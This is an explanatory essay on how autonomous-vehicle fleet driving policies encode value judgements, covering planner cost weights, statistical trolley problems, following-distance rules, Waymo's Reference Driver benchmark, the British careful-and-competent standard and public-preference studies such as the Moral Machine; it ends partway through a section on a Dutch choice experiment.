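# Eliciting and representing human values in the decision policies of autonomous vehicle fleets

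## What a fleet's driving policy decides, and where value judgements enter it

An automated vehicle is designed to drive itself within set conditions, such as a mapped part of a city, without needing a human driver to take over. A company that runs such vehicles as taxis gives them all the same software and operating rules. These make up its fleet policy, which determines how close a car passes to a cyclist, how fast it drives past a school, which streets it uses and which districts have a service. In each of these choices, one person gains some safety, time or access and another loses some. Each choice therefore involves a value judgement, even where the engineers who made it thought of it as tuning.

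Since the mid-2010s, philosophers, psychologists and engineers have worked on how to find out what people value in such choices and how to put the findings into software. Much of that work grew out of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Such dilemmas are a small part of what a fleet policy decides. Most of the policy concerns ordinary traffic, where a fleet makes millions of decisions and each one matters very little.

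Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (Ramirez, Reuters) gives an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. The targets come from unnamed people cited in the original report, and Waymo had not answered Reuters' request for comment. As of September, the company was completing more than half a million paid rides a week in 15 cities, according to *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027* (UA.News), which is roughly 18 rides per vehicle per day.

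### From sensor readings to a street map

The chain starts with perception. Many times a second, software turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a probability of being a pedestrian, a bicycle or a plastic bag. Someone has to decide how probable "pedestrian" must be before the car brakes. Raising that threshold spares the passengers and the driver behind the consequences of braking for plastic bags, but increases the risk to pedestrians.

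The software next predicts where each object will be over the following seconds, again as probabilities. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, mentions a car that approaches a crossing without knowing whether a pedestrian will step out, and must choose how heavily to brake. The street past a school poses the same problem, with children behind parked cars. The speed limit sets only a maximum. On a dry road, with firm braking (7 metres per second squared) and half a second before the brakes act, a car at 30 km/h needs about nine metres to stop and a car at 20 km/h about five. The slower car takes 12 seconds longer to pass 200 metres of school frontage. Sensors cannot measure how many seconds of other people's time those four metres are worth.

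The planner is the part of the software that chooses the vehicle's next path and speed. *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues, 2021) describes its options as a continuous area between the edges of the road, from which the planner selects separate candidate paths. A cost function then scores each candidate by adding up penalties for things such as closeness to others, harsh braking and delay, and the planner chooses the path with the lowest score. The size of each penalty is called its weight.

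A small example with invented numbers shows what a weight does. A car comes up behind a cyclist. It can squeeze past at once with a gap of one metre, or wait four seconds and pass with a metre and a half. Let each second of delay cost 1 point, and let each ten centimetres missing from a metre and a half cost half a point. Squeezing past costs 2.5 points and waiting costs 4, so the car squeezes past. Double the penalty for closeness and squeezing past costs 5, so the car waits. Sensors, map and cyclist are the same in both cases. Only the weight has changed, and with it the treatment of every cyclist whom the fleet meets in that situation. (Real cost functions also contain estimates of the probability and severity of injury, for which several research groups have proposed formulas.)

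Some developers replace part or all of this chain with a learned planner, a neural network trained on large amounts of recorded driving. The gap to the cyclist then depends on the training data, and engineers have to measure it to know its size. *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) notes that even after someone has shown that a machine's decisions are biased, it can remain unclear whether the bias lies in the decision process or in the human behaviour the machine learned from.

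Routing and dispatch operate above the level of the single vehicle. Routing software picks the streets, and using a residential road may save a passenger two minutes but bring several hundred extra cars a day past residents who get no ride out of it. Dispatch software decides which car goes to which customer and where empty cars wait, and the company's managers set the boundary of the service area. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg estimates that show how unevenly a fleet can be spread: at least 900 Waymo vehicles for a little over 310 square kilometres in Los Angeles, and at least 500 for more than 900 square kilometres in Phoenix. That is nearly three vehicles per square kilometre in Los Angeles and little more than half a vehicle in Phoenix. The figures are minimums, so the ratios are rough, and differences in demand may well explain much of the gap. Still,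 someone chose where to put the cars, and a person living one street outside the boundary gets no ride, however many cars operate inside it.

### The unavoidable crash and the repeated small risk

In an unavoidable-harm case, every available action is likely to hurt someone. Keeling gives the example of a car on a two-lane bridge when a bus swerves into its lane. The car can either brake and hit the bus or swerve and hit the side of the bridge. Philosophers simplify such situations into trolley cases. In Keeling's definition, the vehicle in a trolley case has two possible actions and full information about the outcome of each. Each action distributes benefits and burdens among at least two parties, whose interests cannot all be met.

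Very little of this matches what a planner does. Geisslinger and colleagues object that real outcomes are uncertain, that a planner chooses from a continuous range of paths, and that a trolley case often leaves out how the danger arose, which may matter for who should bear it. They also note that a trolley already has a track, so a bystander can leave the switch alone. A planner has no such default, because it computes the path straight ahead in the same way as a swerve.

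A fleet needs values beyond safety to choose between paths that all probably end in an injury. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2019), in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, observe that the first two principles of Germany's ethics code for automated driving put safety first, and that everyone agrees cars ought to save lives. But they call a car built only to avoid casualties an implicit ethical agent, meaning that its designers have kept it away from bad outcomes but have given it no means of choosing between different kinds of harm.

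Such moments are rare, and a company could reasonably put off the matter if it involved nothing else. The statistical trolley problem, which Krügel and Uhl (2022) credit to Bonnefon and colleagues in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, arises every day. Awad and colleagues illustrate it with a car in a middle lane, between a truck and a cyclist. Every centimetre the car moves shifts a little risk between the truck, the cyclist and the car's own passengers. On a single trip nothing happens, but over millions of miles these small shifts add up to a certain number of deaths in each group, though nobody can say beforehand who will die. Rahwan made the point less formally in Prospect's *Driverless cars and a new kind of trolley problem*, writing that a car's position in its lane or how aggressively it overtakes can change the risks to cyclists, passengers and pedestrians.

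Awad and colleagues illustrate the problem with hypothetical numbers. Conventional cars kill 100 people, 80 of them passengers and 20 cyclists. Program A would kill 15 passengers and five cyclists, while program B would kill one passenger and 19 cyclists. Both programs save 80 lives, so they are equally good if the only aim is to minimise deaths. But program A cuts passenger deaths by 81 per cent and cyclist deaths by 75 per cent, whereas program B cuts cyclist deaths by only 5 per cent, and 79 of the 80 lives it saves are those of passengers. A company that sells rides to passengers has a commercial reason to prefer B, and its overall safety record would look as good as it would under A.

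Researchers disagree about how far judgements about the stark cases carry over to the statistical ones. Keeling argues that trolley cases help settle which features of an outcome count (harm, responsibility, fairness), a question that comes before any calculation with probabilities. Awad and colleagues make a weaker claim, that answers about cases where death is certain give researchers a starting point for the statistical version but do not solve it.

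### One policy in every car

A hypothetical fleet of 3,000 vehicles, each passing 20 cyclists a day, would make about 22 million passes a year. Suppose that driving ten centimetres further from the cyclist shifts a one-in-ten-million risk of injury on each pass from the cyclist to someone in a car in the next lane. No one on the road could notice the change, but each year it would shift about two injuries from cyclists to people in cars. With a fleet of 20,000, it would shift nearly 15.

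A human driver who passes 20 cyclists a day for fifty years makes 365,000 passes. Over all those passes, the same ten centimetres would have about one chance in 27 of moving a single injury, so it would be odd to hold a moral inquiry into one driver's choice of distance.

Human drivers taken together produce statistics of the same kind. Some leave cyclists a wide gap and others pass close, and the number of casualties reflects the mixture. But nobody chose the average gap, and nobody can change it quickly. A fleet operator can do both, because its engineers set the behaviour in advance and without time pressure, and an update carries it to every vehicle. A mistaken value therefore spreads as fast as a good one. Awad and colleagues see an opportunity in this, since programmers can have cars do what people would want on reflection, whereas a frightened driver acts on impulse.

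The exchange of risk need not be one for one, either. If the ten centimetres took two units of risk off cyclists for every unit they added elsewhere, the invented fleet would injure about four fewer cyclists and two more car occupants a year, and anyone trying to minimise total injuries would accept the trade. If the ratio were reversed, a company would need some other reason to favour cyclists. Krügel and Uhl suggest that cyclists could be favoured because they impose less risk on others than cars do. An operator may not be able to measure differences of one in ten million, however, since proving them takes enormous mileage.

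### Getting values in

Putting people's values into a policy involves elicitation, representation and aggregation. Elicitation means finding out what people value, through surveys, choice tasks, interviews or deliberation. Representation is the form a value takes in the policy, which can be a weight, a limit, a ranked rule or a learned reward. Aggregation means combining many people's values into one policy. A fleet cannot avoid it, because a car can take only one position in its lane at a time, even when people disagree about where it should be.

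Krügel and Uhl's experiment shows the gaps between eliciting, representing and aggregating values. Participants in Germany saw a drawing of a self-driving car between two other road users and could move it left or right in 99 steps. The middle position gave the lowest overall chance of a collision, and the instructions said that any collision would kill everyone involved. On average, participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it, and they did much the same when they imagined themselves as the self-driving car's passenger. Of the 4,104 people who began, 1,807 answered both control questions correctly and stayed in the study, which makes it harder to treat them as a sample of the German public. To represent the participants' preference in a driving policy, an engineer would have to turn it into a term in a cost function, and the car would need to count the people in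 neighbouring vehicles and deal with crashes that injure without killing. Aggregating the answers by averaging can also produce a position that nobody chose, such as the middle when half the participants want the car well to the left and half want it well to the right.

A mature method for this work would pass four tests:

- Answers are stable. People say much the same thing a month later, or after the researcher has changed the wording or the picture.
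- Their combination is legitimate. Those who live with the policy, including people who wanted something else and people who never buy a ride, have good reason to accept how many answers became one.
- The software does what people asked for. The gap on the road matches the gap in the elicited answers, in rain and heavy traffic as well as in simulation.
- Outsiders can check it. A regulator or a cyclists' association can establish all this without taking the company's word.

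The tests are independent. Stable answers and a fair vote don't help if the planner learned which gaps in traffic are acceptable from recordings of impatient drivers, and a planner may faithfully apply a weight based on answers people would change if asked again. Awad and colleagues ask for most of the same things. They say researchers should elicit the public's expectations, put them in terms an engineer can use, and describe the machine's behaviour so that citizens, or agencies acting for them, can compare it with what they wanted. They expected the process to take many rounds and to be "painfully slow".

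Geisslinger and colleagues list requirements for the ethical theory used in the software. It should represent reality, be technically feasible, apply in every kind of situation, be accepted by society, and be explainable and transparent. It should apply in every kind of situation because a vehicle often cannot tell in advance that a situation will turn critical, and a method that starts working only at the moment of the crash would act too late. In 2021, they knew of no published motion-planning framework that could carry out a practical ethical policy, and they proposed one. By January 2024, when Krügel and Uhl published the journal version of their survey, researchers could ask the public about everyday risk in a form close to the choice a motion planner makes, which is where to position the vehicle between two neighbouring road users.

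## The view that careful driving is enough

Many engineers think a fleet needs no research into moral opinion, because good driving already reflects the values that matter. A car that watches the road, keeps its distance and slows down in time should almost never have to choose between victims. On this view, a company does more good by building such cars than by ranking the people they might hit.

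Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026) reports that David Twohig, who used to head a department for future vehicles at Waymo, told journalists that year that philosophers and the press discuss whether a car should save a mother and child or a group of ten, but engineers do not. He said engineers design the car to stay out of such situations and, above all, never to react too late, as people do. Caradisiac attributes a similar position to Volvo Autonomous Solutions, the Volvo Group's driverless transport business. Some academics agree. De Freitas, Anthony and Alvarez, whom Keeling quotes, wrote in 2019 that the safety gains people rightly expect are "utterly unlikely to come from considering trolley dilemmas".

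Simple arithmetic supports this view. Suppose a car brakes at 7 metres per second squared after a delay of half a second, and a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead. At 50 km/h, the car hits the pedestrian at about 32 km/h unless it swerves. If the software has detected people standing between parked cars and already slowed to 35 km/h, the car stops with more than three metres to spare and does not need to swerve.

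The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich gives a more general reason, which Keeling summarises. A car is unlikely to be in a dilemma unless it is going so fast that it probably lacks the control to decide who gets hurt.

In the rare case that slowing early fails, the natural default is to brake hard and stay in the lane. Braking lowers the speed of any crash that follows. Staying in the lane keeps the car where other people expect it and avoids endangering someone on the pavement or in the next lane who had no part in the conflict. Braking is also the less harmful mistake if the "pedestrian" turns out to be a plastic bag. A car that braked has lost a few seconds and perhaps alarmed the driver behind, while a car that swerved may have hit a cyclist its sensors missed.

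### A formula for following distance

"Drive carefully" has to become numbers before a computer can follow it. In 2017 Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. No rule can keep a car out of every crash, since another driver can always run into it. The three engineers aimed at a narrower guarantee: a car that keeps the rules will not cause a crash, provided that other road users stay within certain assumed limits. The best-known rule gives the minimum distance *d* behind another car:

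*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*

Here *v* is the speed of the rear car, *u* is the speed of the front car, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The hardest acceleration the rear car might apply before it responds is *a*, the weakest braking it will then apply is *b*, and the hardest braking the front car can manage is *B*. The formula describes a worst case in which the front car brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car accelerates until its response time is over and then brakes only at *b*. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's stopping distance. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

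Let both cars travel at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared and front-car braking of 8. The rear car covers 7.9 metres before it brakes, by which time it is doing 16.5 metres per second. The front car needs 14.1 metres to stop. What remains is to choose *b*:

| Assumed own braking (m/s²) | Own braking distance | Required gap |
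|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34.0 m | about 28 m |
| 6 | 22.7 m | about 16.5 m |

Assuming that a car can brake at 6 m/s² rather than 4 m/s² shortens the minimum gap by more than 11 metres, to 16.5 metres. If every car were 4.5 metres long and kept exactly the minimum gap, a lane would carry about 2,570 cars an hour with the shorter gap and 1,670 with the longer one. But if a car follows at 16.5 metres and a wet road limits its braking to 4 m/s², in the worst case it hits the stationary car in front at about 34 km/h. Planning to brake at 6 m/s² also gives the driver behind less time to react.

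Engineers can measure how brakes and tyres perform in the rain, but they have to judge how unlikely a failure must be before a planner may ignore it, weighing risk against traffic flow. The formula at least reduces that judgement to one number, which a regulator can read and dispute.

### The Reference Driver

A rule for following distance does not settle how well a car should cope when somebody else swerves into its lane, so developers compare the car with a human driver. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) presented its Reference Driver, or ReD, a computer model developed with Delft University of Technology, as a benchmark for how a careful and competent driver would respond in a conflict. The company uses it to assess how well its software avoids crashes. An earlier Waymo model estimated when an attentive driver would react, and ReD also simulates what that driver would do next. This approach expresses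 values as a standard of performance, without requiring anyone to state how much one person's safety counts against another's.

Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) describe the model in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. Four of the seven authors work at Waymo. Active inference is a neuroscience theory that living things act to keep surprise low, where "surprise" includes any departure from the states they prefer. The simulated driver infers another vehicle's distance and speed from how large the vehicle looks and how fast its image grows, but misses growth below a certain threshold. The driver then samples many paths the other vehicle could take, favouring those that obey the rules of the road until the vehicle breaks them. Surprise builds up as the current plan looks worse, and the driver makes a wholly new plan only when surprise crosses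 a threshold. Even then, the driver considers a limited number of options and needs 0.2 seconds to move its foot between the pedals.

The model scores plans for holding the desired speed, staying in the lane and on the road, braking and steering gently, avoiding a collision or at least reducing the impact speed, and keeping a safe margin. It also gives some credit to plans that gather useful information. These preferences work like the penalties in a planner's cost function, and they conflict in the same way. The simulated driver usually brakes at low speeds and tends to swerve at higher speeds, because losing a lot of speed is then penalized more than leaving the lane. The model also ranks entering the opposite lane above leaving the road. A careful driver on this model therefore sometimes swerves instead of braking in its lane, and the benchmark includes a ranking of where to go.

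Schumann and colleagues adjusted the parameters by hand to match human behaviour in two kinds of conflict, and then tested the model on a third:

- The car in front brakes hard. In 896 simulations, the model took longer to brake when the gap was longer, in line with a meta-analysis of human response times, and braked harder when the situation was more urgent.
- An oncoming car steers into the driver's lane. Here the comparison was with a driving-simulator study in Leeds, with 21 or 22 human runs for each of three angles of approach. The model mostly steered the same way as the participants and crashed where they tended to crash.
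- A car turns right at a junction without giving way. The human data came from a simulator in Guelph, Canada, and the parameters stayed as they were. The model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the participants'.

The junction test is the most persuasive, because a model with many adjustable parts can match the data used to tune it. However, the test used only 26 human responses for each of two versions of the scenario.

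A model that closely fits human driving also reproduces human failures. At the middle angle of approach in the Leeds scenario, most participants hit the oncoming car, and the model did so in 82.3 per cent of runs. When the researchers let it consider ten times as many plans, the figure fell to 51.6 per cent. Removing the model's uncertainty about the other car's path eliminated the collisions, but the researchers warn that swerving so early and confidently could cause a crash if the other driver turned back. An automated vehicle that only matched the benchmark in this scenario would hit the oncoming car about four times in five.

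The comparisons show that the simulated driver behaves much like the people in the simulator studies, but this does not make it a careful driver, because reaction times cannot establish that those people drove as well as anyone should. In Waymo's favour, the model is never distracted. In one version of the junction scenario, about a tenth of participants crashed without any visible reaction, and the researchers think distraction may have been the cause.

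The tests also leave out pedestrians, who are at the centre of most ethical discussion. Each test involved one other vehicle, which did not react to the driver, and Schumann and colleagues say the model needs further work on perception before it can represent how people detect a pedestrian walking into the street from the side. They add that nobody has tested it outside Anglo-American traffic, and that drivers elsewhere may have different ideas of what others will do and which lanes they may enter. Waymo has released research code for non-commercial use, so outside researchers can test some of this.

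### Careful and competent in British law

"Careful and competent" driving is already the legal benchmark for human drivers, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. Under British traffic law, driving below this standard is careless, and driving far below it is dangerous. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies the phrase to machines. It requires the government to write a Statement of Safety Principles, which must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and that they make roads in Great Britain safer.

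The draft statement in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper published in June, sets the minimum standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers. The department reasons that this is already stricter than the standard of the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. It adds that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that one might delay vehicles that would save lives. It also prefers to match a draft United Nations regulation that uses the same idea. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the standard was too low for machines with such capabilities.

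People have found it easier to agree on the phrase than to turn it into a test. The department found no clear definition in the responses it received. It rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because small early deployments won't produce enough data to show whether a fleet has met it. The draft instead sets out ten principles for how vehicles should behave, which include obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, behaving predictably and interacting safely with people at most risk. The Dutch vehicle authority has a more concrete standard for automated lane-keeping systems, which is a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

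Lawyers have already criticised some of the draft's wording as weak. Clinch and Chamberlayne, in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, explain why their firm wants vehicles to take active steps to minimise risk rather than "seek" to do so, as the draft puts it. The firm also thought that being "considerate around" pedestrians and cyclists was a weaker requirement than the careful-and-competent standard itself.

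The consultation was due to close on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The technology industry's trade body, techUK, supports the draft. Its *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* (2026) reports that, as of October, the department still had to analyse the responses, and that Parliament must approve the final statement before it takes effect.

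### The objection from ordinary driving

Himmelreich doubts that cars will face trolley cases, but he does not conclude that careful driving settles the ethical questions. Keeling counts him among the writers who find the moral problem in normal driving. Noah Goodall, a transport engineer, also wants to move the discussion from trolley cases to risk management, which weights the severity of each outcome by its likelihood.

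In the example of the pedestrian between the parked cars, the car was travelling at 35 km/h and stopped for someone who stepped out 15 metres ahead. If the person steps out eight metres ahead, the same car hits them at about 26 km/h. To stop in time, it would have had to slow to 27 km/h beforehand, or to 20 km/h for someone five metres ahead. No useful speed rules out every such collision, so advice to slow early doesn't settle how early or how much. Engineers who use this advice to avoid the dilemma have already traded pedestrians' safety against other people's time when they set the speed.

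A patent granted to Google in 2015 describes the same kind of trade-off. A self-driving car is waiting behind a truck that hides the traffic light. Moving into the left lane would give the car a better view but carry a small risk of hitting a vehicle its sensors have missed. The software assigns values to the information and to the possible crash, then compares them. The scene doesn't resemble a trolley case, and a driver who moved over would hardly think of it as an ethical decision.

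Following distance can also divide risk between groups, which is another form of the statistical trolley problem. Suppose a developer decides that cars should leave extra room behind heavy vehicles, because hitting one does more damage. The fleet then follows small cars more closely than heavy vehicles. If poorer people tend to own the small cars, they bear more of the risk of being hit from behind, though the developer only wanted to reduce harm.

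Keeling offers a different objection, that trolley cases can be relevant even if automated vehicles never meet one. They would be irrelevant only if a case had to happen for us to learn from it, which he thinks is plainly false. The ideal gas law describes quite well how pressure, volume and temperature depend on one another in real gases, even though no real gas is ideal. Trolley cases also simplify, isolating a single feature of an action to see whether it matters.

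Keeling uses a hypothetical case to test the claim that a driver's main goal is to avoid harm. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. The automated vehicle can brake, letting the motorcycle hit the crowd and kill several people, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him but saving the crowd. If only the amount of harm counted, the vehicle would have to accelerate. Keeling expects most people to find braking permissible, because braking allows harm, whereas accelerating would inflict it.

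His example supports the engineers' default, but on moral grounds, which they had hoped to avoid. The policy of braking in lane rests on the assumption that steering into a new victim is worse than failing to save the one ahead. Many people believe this, but not all. The assumption is also harder to apply to a planner, which, as Geisslinger and colleagues noted, has no default path.

Keeling also concedes that a car can't run an algorithm that takes trolley cases as input, because it will rarely know how many people are involved or how likely each is to survive. He wants moral principles to inform the design choices engineers make with philosophers and other interested parties, which is much less than the ethics module some engineers fear.

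### Do engineers need a moral theory?

The engineers can best reply by accepting that ordinary driving distributes risk. Human drivers have always distributed it, and the law requires them to be careful and competent but has never required them to have a theory of justice. Courts have long applied that standard to particular cases. A company that holds its cars to the same standard relies on a public judgement rather than on weights it invented itself.

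Himmelreich's work partly supports this reply. He argues that because people disagree about moral principles, any answer for automated vehicles must be a compromise that society broadly accepts. The careful-and-competent standard is plausibly such a compromise. In an earlier government consultation, 56 per cent of respondents favoured it and 39 per cent opposed it. In six workshops across three locations, members of the public supported it moderately, and more strongly once they understood that it was stricter than average driving, although they often found the phrase ambiguous. Keeling agrees that broad acceptance is necessary but denies that it is enough, since a society can accept an immoral rule.

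Evidence from the road also supports the reply. The Department for Transport cites Waymo's research on 56.7 million miles driven in the United States without a human at the wheel. The company reports 92 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 82 per cent fewer involving cyclists than human drivers have. If those figures hold, both groups are much safer, and a fleet built for careful driving has not protected its passengers by putting pedestrians and cyclists at greater risk. The department cautions that the results come from one operator and may not apply to others or to British roads. The results also compare the fleet with human drivers in general rather than careful ones.

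The standard works well where careful drivers agree, for instance that nobody should tailgate or speed past a school, but it helps much less where they differ. One careful driver leaves a cyclist 1.2 metres and another leaves 1.8, and no court would fault either, but a fleet needs one policy for thousands of cars. The draft British statement adds to this standard. Under its sixth principle, vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", and somebody will have to decide what counts as disproportionate.

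## The view that the public should be asked

Careful drivers disagree about some choices, such as how much room to leave a cyclist. Many researchers think a fleet's policy on these choices should come from the people who will live with it. A passenger who dislikes the way a robotaxi drives can take the bus, but a cyclist beside it never agreed to the risk that the company's software partly sets, and cannot opt out. Engineers and philosophers have no special authority to decide how much risk to a cyclist is justified to save a passenger time. On this view, a policy that puts risk on everyone should reflect what people in general judge acceptable.

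Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) also argue in *The Moral Machine experiment* that even if ethicists agreed on how cars should handle dilemmas, their agreement would be useless if citizens rejected it and refused to switch to driverless cars. They accept that a government may have good reasons to overrule public opinion, but think it should know that it is doing so and be ready to explain why.

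An ordinary opinion poll won't give an engineer the weights a planner needs. In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (2025), Gros, Kester and colleagues asked participants which features of an outcome a car should always consider. Every participant chose physical harm, but that answer doesn't tell an engineer how much weight to give it. Few people could state a weight, just as someone looking for a flat usually can't say what an extra bedroom is worth per month but can choose between two flats.

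In a discrete choice experiment, researchers describe options that differ in several ways at once, ask people to choose, and work out from many choices how much each feature mattered. If the method works, it captures trade-offs that people make but cannot put into words.

### Forty million decisions

The best-known attempt to ask the public began in June 2016, when a group at the MIT Media Lab opened a website called the Moral Machine. Visitors saw a driverless car whose brakes had failed. It would kill one group if it stayed in its lane and another if it swerved, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. The site gathered 39.61 million decisions from more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

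Each group had between one and five members, drawn from 20 characters that included a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, a homeless person, an executive, a criminal, a dog and a cat. A session consisted of 13 dilemmas. Two dilemmas tested each of six features: species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The remaining dilemma was random. In every dilemma, the software also varied which group would die if the car stayed in its lane, whether the potential victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether any pedestrians were crossing legally. This gave about 26 million possible dilemmas, so a visitor was very unlikely to see the same one twice.

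The random variation let Awad and colleagues estimate the effect of each feature separately. In some of the age dilemmas the younger group was straight ahead, and in others it was in the next lane or inside the car. Across millions of answers these differences balance out. The effect of age is the share of cases in which visitors spared the younger group minus the share in which they spared the older one. Awad and colleagues put it at 0.49. Since exactly one group survives, visitors must have spared the younger group about three times in four. The effect of staying in the lane was 0.06, a split of 53 to 47 in favor of staying.

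Passengers can't cross on a red light, so the researchers compared them with pedestrians only in scenes without signals. For social status, they compared only executives with homeless people.

Visitors most strongly preferred sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Their next strongest preferences were for sparing people who crossed legally, people of higher status, fit people, and women. They only weakly preferred sparing pedestrians over passengers, and had an even weaker preference for staying in the lane.

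This order depends partly on the site's design, which nearly always set young against old and men against women and so drew attention to age and gender. In their supplement, Awad and colleagues expect that adding dilemmas between similar groups would halve the effects of species, age, gender, fitness and status, and increase the effects of legality, of being a pedestrian and of staying in the lane. The features with weak effects are especially important for a fleet because they come up on every trip, whereas a planner can rarely distinguish an executive from anyone else.

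### Agreement and disagreement between countries

Nearly half a million visitors also answered questions about their age, gender, education, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics reversed a preference. For example, both men and women favoured sparing female characters, though women did so more strongly.

Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, described each by its nine effects, and used an algorithm to group the most similar ones. Three clusters emerged:

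- The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries.
- The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker there.
- The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with a history of French rule. Respondents there had a stronger preference for sparing the young, women and the fit, and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets.

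The clusters roughly follow a cultural map that other researchers had drawn from different data, which suggests that the site recorded more than random clicking. In countries with more economic inequality, respondents treated executives and homeless people more unequally. Awad and colleagues suggest that regular encounters with inequality may shape people's moral preferences. If so, a fleet that copied those preferences would reproduce the inequality in its driving.

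Defenders of asking the public can reply that a survey at least exposes such a preference, so a legislature can refuse to act on it. Germany's ethics code already rejects distinctions by age, even though the preference for sparing the young was one of the site's strongest results. But if legislatures can overrule the public in this way, public opinion is only one consideration among several, and somebody still has to decide which of the public's preferences count.

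Awad and colleagues warned against treating their results as conclusive. Visitors chose to take part, so they may not represent their countries, and the scenes left out uncertainty about who the victims were and whether they would die. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) argue that the site's forced choices made visitors appear to want people treated unequally. Awad and colleagues hoped that governments would follow their experiment with inclusive public consultations.

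### A formula with the values left blank

The Moral Machine's creators wanted to start a public conversation. A Dutch group from Utrecht University, the research organisation TNO and Eindhoven University of Technology has gone further and tried to turn people's answers into a formula that a car could use. In *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025) complain that nobody can tell why the Moral Machine's visitors spared children. The visitors may have thought children less able to get out of the way, or they may have thought that everyone deserves a certain number of years of life, an idea known as fair innings. Concern for people who can't move quickly would also protect an 80-year-old with a walking frame, while fair innings would count against her.

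The group works within Augmented Utilitarianism, which Aliman and Kester introduced in 2019. Classical utilitarianism judges an action by its consequences for welfare. The augmented version also considers who acted and what kind of action it was, and leaves the judgement to an "experiencer", a role that members of the public fill in the group's studies. The framework draws on a psychological theory that people perceive harm as an agent damaging a vulnerable victim. Society is supposed to set the numerical weight of each consideration.

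The numbers go into an ethical goal function, a formula that scores outcomes by their morally relevant attributes. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum:

*U*(*x*) = Σ *w*ᵢ *u*ᵢ(*A*ᵢ(*x*))

Here *x* is a possible outcome and *A*ᵢ(*x*) is its level of attribute *i*, such as "severe injury". The function *u*ᵢ turns that level into a score, and *w*ᵢ is the attribute's weight. The car would predict the outcome of each available action and choose the action with the highest total.

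In an earlier paper, *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles* (2024), Gros and colleagues argue for keeping this function separate from the rest of the software. Neural networks would still recognise objects and predict movements. Developers would answer for the car's technical ability, and regulators would oversee its goals, which they could read and change without retraining the networks. The strongest point in favour of the approach is that the car's values are written down, so others can dispute them.

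The framework is only partly "non-normative", the group's term for taking no moral side. It adds up weighted attributes, which implies that enough of a lesser harm can outweigh a greater one. Many people reject that when the greater harm is death or serious injury.

### What a hundred people thought relevant

Before estimating weights, the group had to decide which attributes belong in the formula. It took its initial list from biomedical ethics, where doctors have long had to allocate scarce treatment. It then recruited 100 people on campus, aged 18 to 34, and paid them €10 each.

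Participants read pairs of scenes, one critical and one ordinary. In one critical scene, an empty car with defective brakes approaches a crossing where a supermarket cashier and a lawyer are walking. Participants rated how relevant each attribute was to the car's decision, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely), and explained their answers. When an attribute was tested in several scenes, Gros and colleagues kept its highest average rating.

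| Attribute | Critical scenes | Ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| Psychological harm | 3.69 | 2.81 |
| Perceived vulnerability | 3.55 | 3.27 |
| Moral responsibility of the victim | 3.11 | 2.89 |
| Fair innings | 3.08 | 2.59 |
| Legality of the car's action | 2.42 | 3.07 |
| Leaving the choice to chance | 2.39 | 2.03 |
| Damage to the car | 2.01 | 3.80 |
| Arrival time | 1.99 | 2.37 |
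| Social status | 1.86 | 1.63 |

Physical and psychological harm scored clearly higher in critical scenes, while legality and damage to the car scored clearly higher in ordinary ones. The researchers concluded that one fixed set of weights might not suit both kinds of scene. Social status came last, although it had a noticeable effect in the Moral Machine. They suggest this difference may be because their participants were progressive students, because Europeans may differ from North Americans, and because a choice between two outcomes may push people into answers that don't reflect their views.

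About half the participants thought the list incomplete. Based on their suggestions, the group added energy efficiency and environmental harm, which includes damage to property and animals. The Moral Machine didn't let participants suggest additions, so this is an advantage of the Dutch method. But relevance ratings don't establish how much weight each item should have against the others. Someone can give physical harm a 5 and legality a 3 without saying how serious an offence the car may commit to prevent a broken arm.

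### From choices to weights

To obtain weights, the group ran the choice experiment it published in December 2025. It recruited 89 people through posters and announcements on campus, and removed two who failed checks for attention and consistency. Four in five participants were between 18 and 24. Each participant answered 24 of 30 questions. Each question described in words two actions the car could take, and participants could also choose neither.

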